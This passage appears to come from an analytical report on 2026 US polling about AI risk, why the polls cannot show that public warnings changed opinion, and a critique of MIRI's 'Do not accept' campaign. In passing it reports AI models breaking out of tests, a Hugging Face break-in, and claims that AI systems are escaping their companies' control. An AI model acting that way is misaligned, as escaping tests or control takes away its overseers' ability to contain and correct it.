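Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the future that AI companies hope for, a subject other polls mostly leave out. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

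Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI that has gone right as well as AI that has gone wrong. The street interviewer likewise found, between Chicago and Berkeley, that a comfortable world where nobody is needed upset people far more than extinction did. This suggests that a speaker who wants people to oppose superintelligence may not need to convince them that it would kill anyone.

But some of the answers probably reflect more immediate concerns. For many people "a world without work" means losing a salary, and they may have pictured poverty even if the question promised comfort. It is also easy to push a button in a survey, where nobody has to give up the medical research or the share prices that would be lost. And while 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, only 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist at all. At least some people would apparently accept such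 a machine if it took orders, but the argument about AGI risk is that nobody knows how to ensure it would.

### Why the polls can't show that the warnings worked

Checking whether opinion changed in September requires asking the same question before and after, which two pollsters did. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 39% of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 4, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. Ipsos would have needed roughly 4,000 people each month to detect a 3-point change reliably.

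Quinnipiac University found even less movement. In September 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The larger change came earlier, with an 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Other measures were also rising before Coxon said anything. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 30% were angry about AI in August, up from 19% in late 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73% in 2025.

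There is some evidence on the other side. YouGov titled the report on its 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. The questions about harm to society and daily life might also fail to measure the kind of change a warning about extinction would cause. Someone could read Coxon's post, become afraid for humanity and still find AI useful at work.

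Even a clear rise in concern in September wouldn't show that the warnings had caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in the summer that their models had broken out of tests, and investigators were still publishing details in late August. Amodei's essay came out days after Coxon's resignation. President Trump dismissed the fears, which may have moved his supporters and opponents in opposite directions. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider on support for a pause, at 58% to 44%.

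Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. Comparing them with the other 31% would not isolate the effect of the news, because people who were already worried about AI had more reason to follow it.

A pollster who had questioned a panel of people in August could get better evidence by questioning the same people again, which would at least show who had changed their mind. A survey already running on 8 September would allow a sharper comparison between people who answered just before Coxon's post and those who answered just after, though only for the few days until Amodei's essay. The cleanest method is still an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to read Coxon's post, Hubinger's reply, the same claims from a university professor, or an unrelated text, and question them again a month later. Comparing responses to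 the professor and the insiders would also show whether leaving a job in protest makes a warning more believable. However, many participants would already have heard of Coxon, so any effect would look smaller than it was in September.

### Worried and doing nothing

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and didn't seem to think it very silly. Then he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

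Theusch would count as worried in almost any of these polls, but their results would not predict that he would write to his senator. Respondents rated each danger or goal separately, so they could call them all important. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. When Seismic asked people to name important problems themselves, several others ranked ahead of AI.

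It is also unclear how a worried person should vote. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better able to handle it. Some of the gap between concern and action is therefore reasonable, because a person can think a danger is serious and still see no candidate or local decision that would let them act on it.

Some of the gap may also come from answers that people don't quite mean. In the Politico poll, at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity but didn't choose a pause. They may think a pause would fail or would hand the lead to China. But if the 17% meant "almost certain" in its ordinary sense, over 40 million American adults would expect, or at least could hardly rule out, the death of everyone they know. Their behaviour suggests that many of them were expressing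 alarm or dislike rather than making a forecast.

MIRI's plans show how far poll answers can be from political action. In December 2025 MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much the growing attention would lead to action. It now asks supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington, which it will hold only if 100,000 people promise to come. The 38% who told Quinnipiac University they are "very concerned" about human survival represent about 100 million adults, so pledges from one in a thousand of them would be enough.

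### "Do not accept"

In November MIRI, whose president made the case in person at Harvard, took it to people who hadn't asked to hear it. With an agency called Don't Panic, it made a short film and a website, *Do not accept*, and planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. The idea is that AI companies have signed the public up to terms it never read. The website lists five of them:

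1. AI systems are already escaping the companies' control.
2. The companies don't understand how the systems work.
3. They keep breaking their commitments to make AI safe.
4. This will very likely kill everyone.
5. They can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

MIRI gives news reports and quotations under each term, starting with the Hugging Face break-in. Those under the third term include Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development it couldn't make safe, which the company dropped in 2026. At the end, visitors can add their names to say that they do not accept the terms.

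In *rcc's Shortform* on 10 November, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. The film warns that artificial superintelligence threatens everything we love, but according to rcc, neither the film nor the website defines the term, and some viewers might confuse it with Trump's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence". The film also doesn't explain why such a system would threaten anyone. In rcc's view, an emotional appeal works when people feel bad about something and then learn what to do about it. The film makes viewers feel bad about extinction and asks them to stop superintelligence, but doesn't connect the two, so rcc thinks it can only persuade them that extinction is bad, which they already believed.

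Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. He thought the term "artificial superintelligence" more or less explains itself, and that there are already plenty of intellectual introductions for people who like arguments, while many others respond better to an emotional appeal first and reasons later. Seth Herd, whose template for conversations also starts with the conclusion, thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people really care. He added that the Hugging Face incident had been in the news. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, so the Terminator seems far-fetched to them. On balance, the forum's readers voted against rcc, but they already know the argument and are poor judges of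 how the film looks to someone who doesn't.

The polls support Biddulph on one point. In the Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey, about a third of Americans named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, so a film can assume that a good part of its audience has heard the idea, but not that they know a reason for it. Many Americans still believe that AI only follows orders. They are missing the step in the argument that rcc describes, and if a film skips it, that belief gives them a reason to dismiss the film's frightening claim.

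Viewers who go on to the website get part of the explanation. The first two terms cover the steps about capability and training, and MIRI compares training to breeding animals, as Soares did with his razor crabs. The list then moves to broken promises and from there to everyone's death. None of the five terms covers the step about unintended aims, which explains why a system that nobody understands would do something fatal. That step is the one that most often needs explaining.

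The fourth term's "very likely" is also weakly supported. Its evidence includes the 2023 statement on extinction, which gives no probability, and the Politico poll, which shows what the public fears. MIRI's leaders do believe "very likely", but that is well above the 10% given by Hubinger, one of the most alarmed people still working at a leading company. A visitor who notices the difference may start to doubt the well-supported terms too.

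The campaign is better designed to get people to act. Companies that break promises are a clear target for anger, and anger was associated with willingness to act in Social Change Lab's experiment. Adding a name also takes only seconds. The website keeps a count of the names, but a large total wouldn't show that the film had persuaded anyone, because people who already agreed with MIRI would sign first. Nobody in the LessWrong arguments cited a test of the film, and MIRI reports none on the campaign's website. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI said the effectiveness of its channels was hard to measure.

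A cinema campaign is easier to measure than most, provided MIRI doesn't rely on national polls. Suppose the film raises concern by 5 percentage points among those who see it, and one in ten people in a city see it. Concern across the city would rise by half a point, and detecting that would require surveying over 150,000 people there and as many again in cities without the film. But if the film were shown at randomly chosen screenings and audiences were surveyed as they left, about 1,600 people from screenings with the film and 1,600 from screenings without it would be enough to detect the 5-point difference, or somewhat more if people at the same screening tend to think alike. Interviewers could also ask what superintelligence is and why anyone thinks it dangerous, which would settle the dispute between rcc and Biddulph.
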